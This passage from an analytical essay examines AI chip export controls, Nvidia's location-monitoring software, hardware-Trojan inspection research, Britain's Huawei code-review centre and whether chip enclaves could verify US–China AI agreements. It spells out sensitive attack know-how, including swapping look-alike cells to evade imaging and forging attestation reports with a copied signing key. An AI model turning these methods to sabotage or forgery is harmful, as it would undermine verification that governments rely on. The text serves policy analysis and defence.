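The case for the bill is fairly strong. An export licence is of little use if officials cannot tell where the chips went after delivery. A declared location check reveals much less than an inspection of the data centre, and buyers know about it before they pay. The check might also let the US government approve some sales it would otherwise refuse.

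Critics told Export Compliance Daily that location tracking would worry customers and could lead to more intrusive controls on the chip. The second concern has some basis. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill, told Reuters in May 2025 that he also wanted to prevent chips from starting up unless they were properly licensed. In November 2026 he was planning a stricter bill for the new year that would require a licence to operate advanced AI chips, according to an article on a Greek technology site (Βλαχάκης, 2026). If the chip itself enforced the licence, refusing to renew the licence would work as a kill switch, though the buyer would know about it.

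The Chip Security Act was not yet law in early December 2026. Newsroom America described it as one of three chip bills lawmakers were considering for the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach three export-control bills. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so whatever is in the final text will probably become law.

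### From optional software to a requirement

In December 2025 Nvidia announced software that would let data-centre operators monitor their chips and their location. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* explains that the operator installs an open-source program, which sends readings to a dashboard on Nvidia's platform. The readings cover power use, workload, memory traffic and the connections between chips. Reuters reported that the software would use the chips' confidential-computing features and estimate location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers.

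Using the software was optional. Nvidia said the software could only observe the chips, so Nvidia could not use it to switch off a smuggled chip that the dashboard showed in China. Anyone can check what the open-source program collects and sends, but its code doesn't show what the closed firmware underneath it can do. The published code therefore supports Nvidia's claims about this program better than its broader claim that the chips contain no backdoors.

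A new US export rule on "remote access" took effect on 19 November 2026. The term here means renting computing power over the internet, not Nvidia getting into a customer's machine. According to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*, exporters now need a licence to ship advanced AI chips to any data centre that supplies a lot of computing power to companies in countries barred from buying those chips.

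On 30 November Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, companies that mainly rent out AI chips, to use its monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence. The software would let them verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Commerce Department's export-control office. It already covered more than 100,000 chips, a small share of the millions Nvidia has sold. Nvidia was under pressure at the time. Three days later senators questioned its chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips smuggled to China and the company's sales to Megaspeed, a firm in Singapore (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

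A smuggler is unlikely to install the software on a diverted chip, but the requirement could still help auditors. If a cloud company bought 1,000 chips and only 900 sent reports from its data centre, the auditors would know to ask about the other 100.

The requirement weakens one of Nvidia's arguments. In August 2025 the company rejected a comparison between kill switches and phone-finding features, because "optional software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors." Fleet Intelligence is still software, and customers still install it themselves, but a foreign neocloud that wants Nvidia's chips can no longer refuse it. Nvidia announced the requirement and the cloud company knows the software is there, so it isn't a backdoor, though people who rent the chips from that company may not know about it.

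China can fairly point out that a voluntary check became compulsory for some customers in less than a year. The same announcement introduced a "Global Intelligence/National Security" team, partly made up of former government staff, that will deal with the intelligence community. A company trying to catch smugglers has good reason to want such a team, but a foreign government cannot know what the team discusses with American officials and might take little comfort from the company's assurances.

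### What Nvidia reportedly told Foster

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster told *MIT Technology Review* on 12 November that Nvidia's representatives had been much more confident in private. He said that in technical discussions their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this", although they never put anything in writing.

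According to Newsroom America, Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm this. Βλαχάκης reports that when Nvidia was asked about Fleet Intelligence in October, it did not answer directly but said in a statement that governments and the press had found only insignificant diversion of controlled American products. This may explain why Nvidia thought tracking was unnecessary, but it has no bearing on whether tracking was possible.

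The conversation is alleged, since it rests on Foster's memory and he had a bill to promote. But his account is believable, because Nvidia was already selling chips whose location its own software could estimate. The industry association may also have been sincere. Some of its member companies may find tracking harder than Nvidia does, and a method that works for cooperative customers may not be reliable enough for a law aimed at smugglers.

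The representatives reportedly said that Nvidia could meet the bill's requirements, not that it had secretly done so already, so Foster's account is not evidence of a hidden tracker. If he is right, though, a lawmaker negotiating the requirements for future chips knew more about Nvidia's abilities than the customers who would have to use those chips. Anyone who relied on the industry's public statements would have thought such requirements less practical than Nvidia itself did.

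### The promise to China over Mellanox

Nvidia bought Mellanox, an Israeli maker of networking equipment, for $6.9 billion in 2020. Mellanox had large sales in China, so the deal needed the approval of China's market regulator, which set seven conditions. The regulator published five and withheld the last two, according to China Money Network's *Nvidia’s China Deal Kept From U.S. Investors Raises National Security Questions* (2026), which relays an investigation by CBS News. Lawyers at the firm Akin Gump said at the time that the decision seemed to be the first the regulator had published with redactions, and that the reason might be national security.

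One of the undisclosed commitments came out on 2 December 2026, when Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, testified under oath to two committees of the House of Representatives. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House's committee on China, said that day that Nvidia had struck a secret deal with China's Communist Party, in which it promised "not to onshore critical technology to the United States" (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar*, 2026).

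Nvidia describes the commitment more mildly. *Nvidia's secret deal with China* (Primack, 2026) reports that Teter said the company had promised to keep Mellanox's engineers in Israel instead of moving them to the United States. He said this made no difference to export controls, but admitted he did not understand why China had wanted it. Huang told senators the next day, "It wasn't a secret, it's a non-public agreement." According to *Huang Promised Beijing To Keep Israeli Tech Out of America* (Shalev, 2026), Huang said Nvidia had wanted to keep the engineers in Israel, where its staff had grown from 2,500 at the time of the purchase to about 7,000.

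Nvidia's chief lawyer confirmed the commitment under oath, and both sides agree that it exists but disagree about what it covers. Keeping engineers in Israel is a narrower promise than keeping technology out of the United States, and trade experts consulted by CBS took Moolenaar's wording to refer to production. The growth of the Israeli workforce supports Huang's claim that Nvidia wanted to stay there anyway. But by making the commitment, Nvidia gave up some of its freedom to change its mind.

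CBS also reported that the agreement helped Chinese companies get around export controls by linking weaker Nvidia chips with Mellanox equipment. One of the published conditions required Nvidia to keep supplying China with both chips and networking equipment on fair terms. If the report is right, that condition probably explains the effect much better than the undisclosed promise about Israel does.

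This shows that a government can obtain a promise from a chip company without the company's other customers knowing. It does not suggest that Nvidia altered a product for China. American officials could tell that two conditions were missing from the Chinese decision, but the public learned about the promise only six years later. Taking apart a chip would not have revealed the promise, because it concerned where people worked or where the company made its products.

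Such conditions can also give a government continuing influence over a vendor. In September 2025 China's market regulator said a preliminary investigation had found that Nvidia had broken the antimonopoly law and the terms of the Mellanox approval. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, told CBS that any deal giving China leverage over Nvidia was a security problem for the United States. A Chinese customer could have the same concern about US leverage over Nvidia, whose sales depend on American export licences.

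The terms of those sales may not be fully public either. In the House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of NVIDIA General Counsel* (2026), Moolenaar and Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said Teter's interview had raised questions about Nvidia helping the Chinese company Alibaba negotiate "the security conditions for H200 chips". The H200 is more powerful than the H20, and the US government allows its sale to China case by case. The chairmen did not specify the conditions, which could be as ordinary as rules about who may enter a data centre.

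## What inspection of chips and source code can find

A buyer who doubts a vendor's assurances can try to examine the product. Researchers have found tiny discrepancies between finished chips and their design files, and a British centre spent years reading the source code of Huawei's telecommunications equipment. But no published method can check a whole AI processor, and some kinds of sabotage leave no trace in the silicon.

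### Four methods of inspection

| Method | What inspectors do | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Functional testing | Feed the chip inputs and check its outputs | A function that waits for a rare trigger |
| Comparison with a reference chip | Compare its power use, timing or appearance with those of a chip they trust | A change smaller than the normal variation between chips, or one present in both |
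| Imaging | Remove layers, photograph the circuit and compare it with the design file | Changes that look identical to the original, and flaws in the design itself |
| Code review | Read the source code and firmware | Differences between that code and what the product runs, and anything in the circuit |

Functional testing is cheap and leaves the chip intact, but it can't cover every input. If a hardware Trojan activates only when the chip receives one particular 64-bit number, a tester trying a billion numbers a second would need almost 600 years to test every possible number.

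Inspectors can compare a chip with a reference chip only if they have reason to trust the reference. They can measure several chips, take them apart to confirm that they match the design, and use the measurements as a standard for the rest.

To take a chip apart, a laboratory usually dissolves the plastic package in acid and strips the layers one by one with chemicals, polishing or ion beams. A scanning electron microscope photographs each layer in many small tiles. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 187 papers, describes how software then joins the tiles and identifies the wires and transistors. Inspectors who have the design file can skip much of this work, because they only need to look for differences between the file and the chip.

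### Forty changes to four chips

In 2023, *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, by Puschner, Moos and colleagues, tested this kind of comparison on four chips from successive manufacturing generations. The industry labels these generations in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for newer ones. Thorben Moos had designed the chips during his doctorate, so the team had the original design files. Since nobody could alter the finished chips, he altered the files, and his colleagues had to find the mismatches without knowing where they were.

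Chip designers build circuits from standard cells, small blocks of transistors that each perform a simple logical operation. Each chip differed from the altered file in ten places. In four of them, the chip had a working cell where the file showed only filler, and in the other six it had a different working cell from the one in the file. The team ground and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip, photographed the lowest layer and compared the photographs with the file.

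| Generation | Cells compared | Changes found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | 36 hours |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes, and the three it missed were all replaced cells on the 28 nm chip. The 517 false alarms, about one in 6,600 cells, were few enough for a person to check by eye. Dirt caused some of them. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips*, a speck of dust or a hair can hide a whole row of cells on the 28 nm chip.

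This is a good result for a university laboratory, but the changes were random, and a saboteur would choose cells that are hard to tell apart. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the same photographs to see how hard telling cells apart could be. Comparing the positions of the vias, the vertical metal connections visible as bright dots, revealed all 24 replaced cells, including the three that the first team had missed, but also raised more than 5,000 false alarms on the 65 nm chip.

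However, some cells with different functions had identical patterns of vias. The 28 nm chip had five such pairs, the 90 nm and 40 nm chips had one each, and the 65 nm chip had some that were nearly identical. Most of these cells had opposite functions, such as an inverter, which turns a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0, and a buffer, which passes the bit on unchanged.

Dorschel and colleagues used these pairs to design a Trojan for Ibex, a small processor with a public design. In the 28 nm version, swapping just two cells made the processor treat every program as if it had full privileges. They did not manufacture the chip. A tester could easily catch this Trojan another way, by running an ordinary program that attempts something forbidden and seeing it succeed. A version that waited for a secret trigger could evade that test, but would need many more altered cells.

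The cells themselves look more alike in the newest generation tested, so better microscopes would not necessarily tell them apart. Microscopy that reveals differences in doping might distinguish some of them, but Dorschel and colleagues expect it to be expensive across a whole chip.

### X-rays, and the distance to an AI processor

X-rays can show a chip's wiring without stripping its layers. In ptychography, a narrow X-ray beam moves across the sample in overlapping steps, and a computer reconstructs the structure from the way the X-rays scatter. Levi and Aeppli's team used a version of this on 16 nm chips (*The Naked Chip*, 2022). To test it, they put a small error in the design file, and the error was obvious when they compared the file with the X-ray image.

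The article's claim that the technique can detect any hardware Trojan is too strong, because the images mainly show metal wiring and would probably miss a change in doping. The method is also slow. Scanning a patch 40 micrometres wide, less than the width of a typical human hair, at a resolution of 19 nm took 60 hours.

The sharpest images come from even smaller samples. In 2024 researchers reached a resolution of 4 nm, but they first cut out a piece of chip less than five micrometres across, according to Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record*. The chip was an AMD Ryzen processor from the 7 nm generation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers detail revolutionary new X-ray tech for seeing inside computer chips*, and the images showed its transistors. Collecting the data took 40 hours. Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024) says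 an upgrade of the X-ray source could in theory cut this to one hour.

These experiments used a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces intense X-rays. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) reports that laboratory equipment scanned roughly 1,200 cubic micrometres of a much older, 130 nm chip in about ten hours, down from 240 hours previously. Preparing a chip for scanning can make it hard to put back into service, even if the scan leaves the circuit whole. In *BeST* (2026), for example, researchers exposed a 40 nm microcontroller and thinned it from the back.

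Nvidia's H100 has an area of 814 square millimetres and is made on a much newer process than 28 nm. At the speed Puschner's team achieved on the 28 nm chip, one microscope would need about three and a half years to photograph the H100's lowest layer. At the speed of Levi and Aeppli's 19 nm scan, X-raying the whole chip would take around 3,500 years. Levi and Aeppli expect future X-ray sources to be up to 10,000 times brighter, which would cut this to about four months if the speed rose in proportion. Many microscopes could share the work, but the H100's finer features would also require sharper images, which would probably take longer to capture.

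Published research on taking chips apart also has little on recent generations. Karadağ and colleagues found that most of the papers that disclosed the chip's generation dealt with 180 nm to 28 nm. Only four covered FinFETs, the upright transistors that manufacturers adopted around 2012 and that the H100 uses, and none covered the type that followed. Intelligence agencies may be ahead of universities, since the equipment costs millions of dollars and its main users are in national security. Even so, a state would have no public method to point to that its rival would also accept.

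### How many chips to destroy

Even if a laboratory could fully image an AI chip, doing so would destroy the chip, so the buyer would want to inspect only a sample. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) suggests a procedure called cut-and-choose, in which inspectors pick some chips at random to take apart and image, and the buyer uses the rest.

If a fraction *p* of the chips are altered and inspectors destroy *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one altered chip is about 1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. The following figures assume a purchase of 100,000 chips.

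| Altered chips | Chips destroyed | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (1%) | 300 | 95% |
| 1,000, if the laboratory recognises only half of those it examines | 300 | 78% |
| 5 | 300 | 1.5% |
| 5 | 45,000 | 95% |

Sampling works well against a factory that alters whole batches, but poorly against an intelligence service that alters a few chips for one important machine. If only five chips were altered, the buyer would have to destroy almost half the purchase in testing to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

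The calculation also assumes that the inspectors pick the sample themselves, after the last point when anyone could alter a chip. A sample picked by the seller proves very little. If the inspectors take theirs at the factory, someone can still intercept and alter the remaining chips in transit.

A larger sample doesn't help at all with some kinds of sabotage:

- **A flaw in the design.** Every chip contains it, and every chip matches the design file. Puschner's team explicitly assumed that the design was honest. If Intel had built a fixed secret key into its random number generator, inspectors comparing chips with Intel's files would have found no discrepancy.
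- **A copied signing key.** If someone at the factory keeps a copy of a chip's private key and signs false reports with it, the chip itself is unchanged.
- **A later microcode update.** Inspectors can establish what a chip was like on the day they took it apart. The vendor can still change how the other chips behave a month later.

Inspectors have to understand the design to find the first kind, not just check copies of it. Finding the second depends on how the factory handles keys, and finding the third depends on reviewing each update before it runs.

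### The British centre that read Huawei's code

The longest public record of one state examining a vendor from another comes from the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire. It opened in November 2010 under an agreement between Huawei and the British government, which wanted to limit the risk of using the company's equipment in national telephone networks. Huawei owned HCSEC, but the centre's staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services.

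The centre had unusually good access. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019*, Huawei had approved the centre's new building to hold all of Huawei's source code. The centre had 38 staff at the end of 2018 and evaluated 39 products and three complete network set-ups that year. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) aimed to have every relevant product examined at least once every two years. The head of the NCSC chaired the oversight board, and a Huawei executive was deputy chair. The accountants Ernst & Young checked each year that the centre was independent of Huawei's headquarters.

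The HCSEC Oversight Board's *2016 Annual Report* concluded that any risks to national security had been "sufficiently mitigated". Two years later, according to Commsrisk, the board could give "only limited assurance" of this. In 2019 the board repeated that judgement, said that Huawei had made no material progress on the earlier problems, and described new ones in how the company developed software.

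One problem in 2018 was that the centre could not routinely show that the code it had reviewed was the code in use. It could check by compiling the reviewed code and comparing the result with the installed file, but this requires reproducible builds, which Trask and colleagues also rely on for enclaves. Without them, a different compiler version or time of compilation can change the file, and a malicious change could be hidden among these harmless differences.

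The NCSC wanted reproducible builds for every product used in Britain. In 2020, HCSEC's tenth year, Huawei supplied eight builds whose source code could easily be linked to the installed product, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021). The company promised to do the same from December 2020 for all official releases of its network products sold in Britain. Until a product met this standard, a careful review of its source code could still find mistakes but was weaker evidence of what the equipment was doing.

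The centre did find serious mistakes. In 2019 it discovered critical vulnerabilities in equipment for fixed-line networks, caused by particularly poor code in a part that users could reach. Huawei fixed them and rewrote some of the code, but the board saw no overall improvement in Huawei's engineering quality during 2020.

The reviewers did not find a backdoor, and Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019) notes that the board did not attribute the defects to interference by the Chinese state. "Limited assurance" was still a sensible description of what the reviewers knew, because a deliberate flaw is easier to hide in code with many accidental ones, and an intelligence service that knows about the accidental flaws may not need to add any.

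The arrangement also depended on cooperation that either side could withdraw. Hardware arrived late for six of the centre's nine requests in 2020, though the board said this had not affected the centre's work. More seriously, a contractual matter that year limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products the centre would examine, and the board insisted that the NCSC alone had to make that choice.

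The United States caused even more trouble when it tightened its sanctions on Huawei in May 2020. The NCSC feared that the new rules would prevent it from giving enough assurance about some products, and in July it advised British operators to stop buying those products. The government announced at the same time that operators would have to remove Huawei equipment from Britain's 5G networks by 2027. The centre also had to move to a new company in November 2020 because the sanctions covered Huawei's British subsidiary.

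Huawei had strong commercial reasons to cooperate with Britain, which had experts who could read the company's code. The Swiss specialists who checked their own government's Crypto AG machines had similar advantages. A state that buys chips from a vendor with many other customers may not be able to demand as much cooperation.

### Hardware designed for inspection

Outsiders can look for flaws in a published chip design without the vendor's permission. OpenTitan, a project backed by Google and other organisations, has published a design for a security chip that uses the Ibex processor and can serve as a root of trust. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia have developed Caliptra, an open design for a root of trust inside larger data-centre chips.

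Publishing a design helps only if competent people read it and act on what they find. Dual_EC_DRBG was public too, and it stayed in the standard for years after cryptographers explained the danger. An open design also does not show that the factory followed it. Anyone can read the plans for Ibex, but the two swapped cells in Dorschel's Trojan would appear only in the chip.

Designers can make such changes easier to detect. Dorschel and colleagues recommend leaving out cells that look alike, so that a saboteur has no suitable target. Excluding nine types of cell from the 28 nm Ibex increased the chip's area by only 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%. They also want manufacturers to give each type of cell a different pattern of vias. A company has to take these precautions before it makes the chip.

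Andrew Huang, an American hardware designer, has tried to let owners do some of the checking themselves. Silicon is transparent to infrared light, so an owner with a suitable camera can photograph the circuits in some chips through the back, without removing the chips from the board. The images are too coarse to show individual transistors, but they can show whether large blocks of circuitry are where they should be.

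Huang also designed Precursor, a pocket computer whose main processor is a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), the same kind of configurable chip as Actel's ProASIC3. The owner can compile the processor's design from public source code. This makes it harder for a saboteur at the chip factory to target a secret key, because the saboteur would not know which part of the chip would later hold it. But the FPGA's own circuit is closed and could contain hidden commands like the ProASIC3's. An FPGA is also much slower than a chip built for one purpose, so this approach is better suited to storing keys than to training AI models.

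One compromise would be to put the security functions in a small, separate chip from an older generation. Puschner's team photographed about two square millimetres of a 90 nm chip in 34 hours, so two states could each take apart a fair number of such chips and check how they store keys and generate random numbers. But the states could not inspect the AI processor next to the small chip, which would have to rely on that processor's reports about its own work.

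## Would the same patterns recur if chip enclaves verified AI agreements?

A state that can't inspect a rival's AI processors has to rely on what they report about themselves. An enclave signs its reports, but the signature leads back to the chip's vendor. The history of secretly weakened products suggests an argument against accepting such reports on their own:

1. States have subverted security products when the prize was large.
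2. An enclave scheme would give comparable power to a few vendors under one state's law, through signing keys, microcode and random numbers.
3. The other side could not detect misuse in time.
4. What held for spying on messages also holds for verification.

Therefore, attestation alone should not satisfy a rival.

The conclusion is only that a rival with a lot to lose cannot establish a vendor's honesty by checking signatures. The vendor may well be honest. The fourth premise is the most doubtful, because most of the documented operations stole secrets, whereas a compromised enclave could also produce false reports.

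### Rigged products and ordinary ones

The first premise has strong support. American and German intelligence owned Crypto AG, the NSA altered equipment on its way to Syria, and the designers of TEA1 deliberately cut its key to 32 bits. Even supporters of hardware verification accept it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* cites suspicions about two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG, as a reason to worry about subtle weaknesses in an open design. DES, a cipher from the 1970s, is the weaker example. Critics suspected that the NSA had tampered with its internal tables, but researchers later found that the tables made it unusually resistant to an attack that was secret at the time.

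A product picked at random is probably free of planted backdoors. Companies have sold billions of processors, and nobody has publicly shown that Intel's random number generator or Nvidia's AI chips contain one. Backdoors can seem more common than they are because people remember the rigged products and forget the rest. But intelligence services choose their targets for what they can learn from them. They spent decades on Crypto AG because so many governments trusted it with their secrets, and a chip that two rival powers used to check each other would be at least as tempting.

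Most of the documented operations were American, and China's role in the Juniper break-in is only alleged. A Chinese official who refused to trust an American chip could therefore cite internal American documents, while an American official who refused to trust a Huawei chip would have to argue mainly from motive and opportunity. But the record is lopsided partly because American papers leaked, so it is a poor guide to what either state would do.

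### What a vendor could do for its government

Nvidia's H100 accepts only signed firmware when it starts, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes. The party that approves the firmware is normally the vendor, as Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, point out. A vendor that secretly helped its government could abuse each of the powers in the second premise:

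- **Signing keys.** Anyone with a copy of a chip's key could sign a report about a computation that never took place.
- **Microcode and other firmware.** An update could make a genuine chip misreport its work, copy out data or stop.
- **Random numbers.** Anyone who could predict them could decrypt the enclave's connections and perhaps work out its signing key.

*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) concedes that attestation "moves the trust question rather than dissolving it".

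However, Nvidia is a chip company, not an intelligence service, and it would lose many of its customers around the world if somebody exposed such a deal. Altering a chip's circuit would also be hard to keep secret. A manufacturing specialist told Baker and colleagues that many people in a company would normally learn of a change to an existing chip's design, because it needs several layers of approval.

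This is a good argument against hidden circuits but a weaker one against stolen keys. Copying a key might take only a few people where the vendor installs the keys, and the vendor's management wouldn't have to know. Crypto AG's engineers became suspicious because they saw worse ciphers replace their own, but engineers at a chip company would see no change if a key were copied.

The two states could also take some of these powers away from the vendor. Baker and colleagues suggest revoking the vendor's authority to approve firmware and giving it to the state doing the checking. The states could also simulate a compliant start-up together to work out the correct measurements, instead of downloading them from the vendor. Both ideas would help with updates, but the chip would still carry out the revocation using circuits and permanent start-up code that the vendor designed, so somebody would also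 have to show that the design had no backdoor. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, reviewed the available safeguards from design to manufacture and found that no single one gives enough protection.

Transferring authority over the firmware to the state doing the checking also creates a new problem. In a Chinese data centre, that state would be the United States, and China would hardly feel safer if the US government approved the firmware directly.

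### The weaknesses disclosed in December 2026

A state can gain a similar advantage without a vendor's help if it learns first that the mathematics behind a signature is weak. On 5 December the American AI companies Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Each had found them separately while testing unreleased models. They had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

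The companies did not name an algorithm, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) connects the findings with a warning the NSA issued three days earlier.

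Nobody planted these weaknesses, so they are not backdoors, and telling a government before the public is a reasonable way to handle a dangerous flaw. But if the United States and China had already been using one of the affected algorithms to check each other's enclaves, the US government would have known that the signatures were weaker than they seemed while China went on accepting them. Outsiders can't tell whether the findings affect any real attestation system. The H100 signs its reports with an elliptic-curve method that is older than the post-quantum standards, and it is unclear from the statement whether that method is one of the weak ones.

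The disclosure also bears on an argument for digital verification. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) described the cryptography behind the internet as "profoundly reliable" in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative report *Verification for International AI Governance*, and expected their proposals to survive the arrival of quantum computers. They may still be right, since two states could agree to use only the new standards. Chips already in data centres would be harder to fix, because an update can't necessarily replace an identity key fused into the silicon. The states would also need to agree on what happens when one of them learns of the next weakness. That state might not be the United States, since the companies noted that American labs are not the only ones doing such research.

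### Finding out in time

Crypto AG sold weak machines for decades, and Juniper's customers used the intruder's constant for three years. Parties to an AI agreement would need to detect cheating much sooner, because the rules that Baker and colleagues have in mind cover work that occupies thousands of chips for several months. A state that discovered a forged report after three years might find that its rival had finished the forbidden model long ago and was already using a successor.

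However, a rival would have much more evidence to look for than Crypto AG's customers did. An embassy could not easily tell that somebody was reading its messages, but a secret AI project needs buildings, electricity and staff. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. To detect such projects, they propose protected channels for whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary espionage. The same methods might expose people who tampered with chips.

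This reply works better against a secret project than against a lie about a declared one. If both states know that a data centre is training a model, its size and electricity use will look right. Perhaps only a few engineers would know that the report misstated the training data. Baker and colleagues also expect automation to reduce the number of people who could speak up.

A state that discovered the lie might not say so. Harack and colleagues describe a "disclosure dilemma", in which a government can't reveal what it knows without revealing how it found out. Swiss intelligence similarly withheld its knowledge of Crypto AG from the police, though it also wanted to continue reading the messages. A government could still respond quietly to cheating, for example by breaking the rules itself, but the other countries in the agreement would not know that anyone had cheated.

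The third premise is therefore too strong. A rival would have a fair chance of noticing a large hidden project within months, but a much smaller chance of detecting a false report about work it already knew about.

### Forging a report and reading a message

The NSA could read messages from Crypto AG's machines without altering them, but someone forging an enclave's report has to give the false report to the rival, who can keep it. Years later, the rival could compare it with electricity records, a defector's account or the finished model. If the report proved false, its signature would show that somebody had used a key the vendor had certified. Crypto AG's owners wanted weaknesses they could blame on human error, and a signed report of a computation that never happened is harder to explain that way.

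Forgery is also useful only to a state that is breaking the agreement. That state has to hide both the violation and the forgery, and people involved in one could reveal the other. It also has to keep its reports consistent for as long as it cheats. Eavesdropping doesn't require maintaining a false record, and it can be useful even if neither side is breaking any rules.

The penalty for being caught would probably be higher too. Crypto AG lost some contracts in the 1990s because of public accusations, but the CIA kept the company until 2018. Proof of a forged attestation could end an agreement at once and free the other side to do whatever it had promised not to do.

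Intelligence services have nevertheless reportedly forged signatures. Flame, a spying program that researchers found in 2012, mostly on computers in the Middle East, could pass itself off as a Windows update because its makers had forged a Microsoft certificate. They used an unpublished version of an attack on an old hash function. The *Washington Post*, citing unnamed officials, reported that the United States and Israel had developed Flame, but this remains an allegation. Flame shows that a service may know more about the weaknesses of signatures than the public does. It also shows that using a secret method can expose it, because researchers worked out the attack by studying the forged certificate.

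A government might be able to deny forging an enclave's report more plausibly than forging an ordinary signature. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's own count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's enclave and root-of-trust technologies. An accused government could blame a hacker who had exploited one of these vulnerabilities. Its rival would then know that the report was false but not who was responsible.

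A state cheating on an agreement might also need its backdoor to work for much less time than a spying state would. Reading diplomatic messages stays useful for decades, but a few months of false reports could hide the training of one important model. The higher risk of exposure would do little to deter cheating if the model was valuable enough and the exposure came too late.

The fourth premise is stronger when applied to the theft of secrets. A rival's AI model inside an enclave is worth stealing, as the diplomatic messages were, and a vendor that helped copy it would be doing much what Crypto AG did. The risk to a state from theft or forgery depends largely on where the chip is.

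### The same chip in Virginia and in Shanghai

Suppose the United States and China agree not to train AI models on certain dangerous biological data. Both use the same American-designed chip, and its enclave reports a fingerprint of the training data.

In a data centre in Virginia, the United States secretly trains a model on the forbidden data.

1. The vendor gives the US government a copy of one chip's signing key.
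2. China sends a fresh random number and asks for a report.
3. An ordinary American computer puts that number in a report, adds the fingerprint of a permitted data set and signs it with the copied key.
4. China's software follows the certificates to the vendor's root and accepts the report.

China therefore has to worry about a forged report from the enclave in Virginia. Leakage is little threat to China unless it has sent secret test questions to run there.

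The United States might not even need the vendor's help. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that in 2025 researchers published practical attacks that extract an enclave's secrets with a device inserted between the computer's memory and its socket. Guards would normally keep such attackers out of a data centre, but under an AI agreement the guards might be working for the side that wanted to cheat.

The same chip in Shanghai creates different dangers. The US government would gain nothing by forging a report that China was obeying the rules. It could forge a report of a violation, but China could answer by letting a neutral party repeat the work. China would mainly fear that the chip could leak a Chinese model or shut down during a crisis.

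China has some protection against leakage because it controls the cables, although predictable random numbers would still expose traffic it was sending anyway. It has less protection against a shutdown, because a hidden timer would work even if the chips were disconnected from the internet.

The United States would also have reason to worry about reports from the Shanghai data centre, because China would possess the machines and could try to extract a key and forge reports of its own. If the chip came from a Chinese vendor, each government would have most of the worries that the other has in this case.

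The sceptical conclusion holds for both buildings, but for different reasons. In Virginia, China cannot tell from a report's signature whether the report is true. In Shanghai, China could not learn from the reports whether the chip had other functions, even if every report were true.

The earlier cases match particular weaknesses of such a scheme, but none matches completely.

| Past pattern | Matching weakness in an enclave scheme | What does not carry over |
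|---|---|---|
| Crypto AG, a vendor with secret owners | The vendor's control of signing keys and firmware | The hidden allegiance, since both states know whose law the vendor must obey |
| Dual_EC_DRBG, a standard with room for a secret key | Predictable random numbers | The pressure to accept one country's standard, since two powerful states can negotiate their own |
| Juniper, where an intruder took over a weakness | Theft of the vendor's signing key by another state | The unnoticed software change, if the states compare the software's fingerprint with code they have reviewed |
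| Interdiction of shipments | Extraction of a chip's key on its way to a foreign data centre | The need to intercept anything when the chip stays in the cheating state |
| GEA-1 and TEA1, ciphers weaker than their keys suggested | A special version of the chip for one country | The buyer's ignorance, if both states insist on the same version and can check it |
| Clipper, with access that the government declared | A licensing function that the rival controls | The secrecy, since the other state can refuse the function or bargain over it |
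| The alleged Supermicro implants | Parts of the server that attestation does not cover | The evidence, since nobody has produced an implant |

### Two roots of trust

Several proposals try to limit the damage a dishonest vendor could do. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would have two main components: a separate security processor added to an AI chip, and a tamper-resistant enclosure that houses it (Petrie and Aarne, 2025, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*). For rivals who can't agree on one design, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests using two security processors, one designed and made by each bloc. Everything would pass through both, and the device would lock if their outputs differed.

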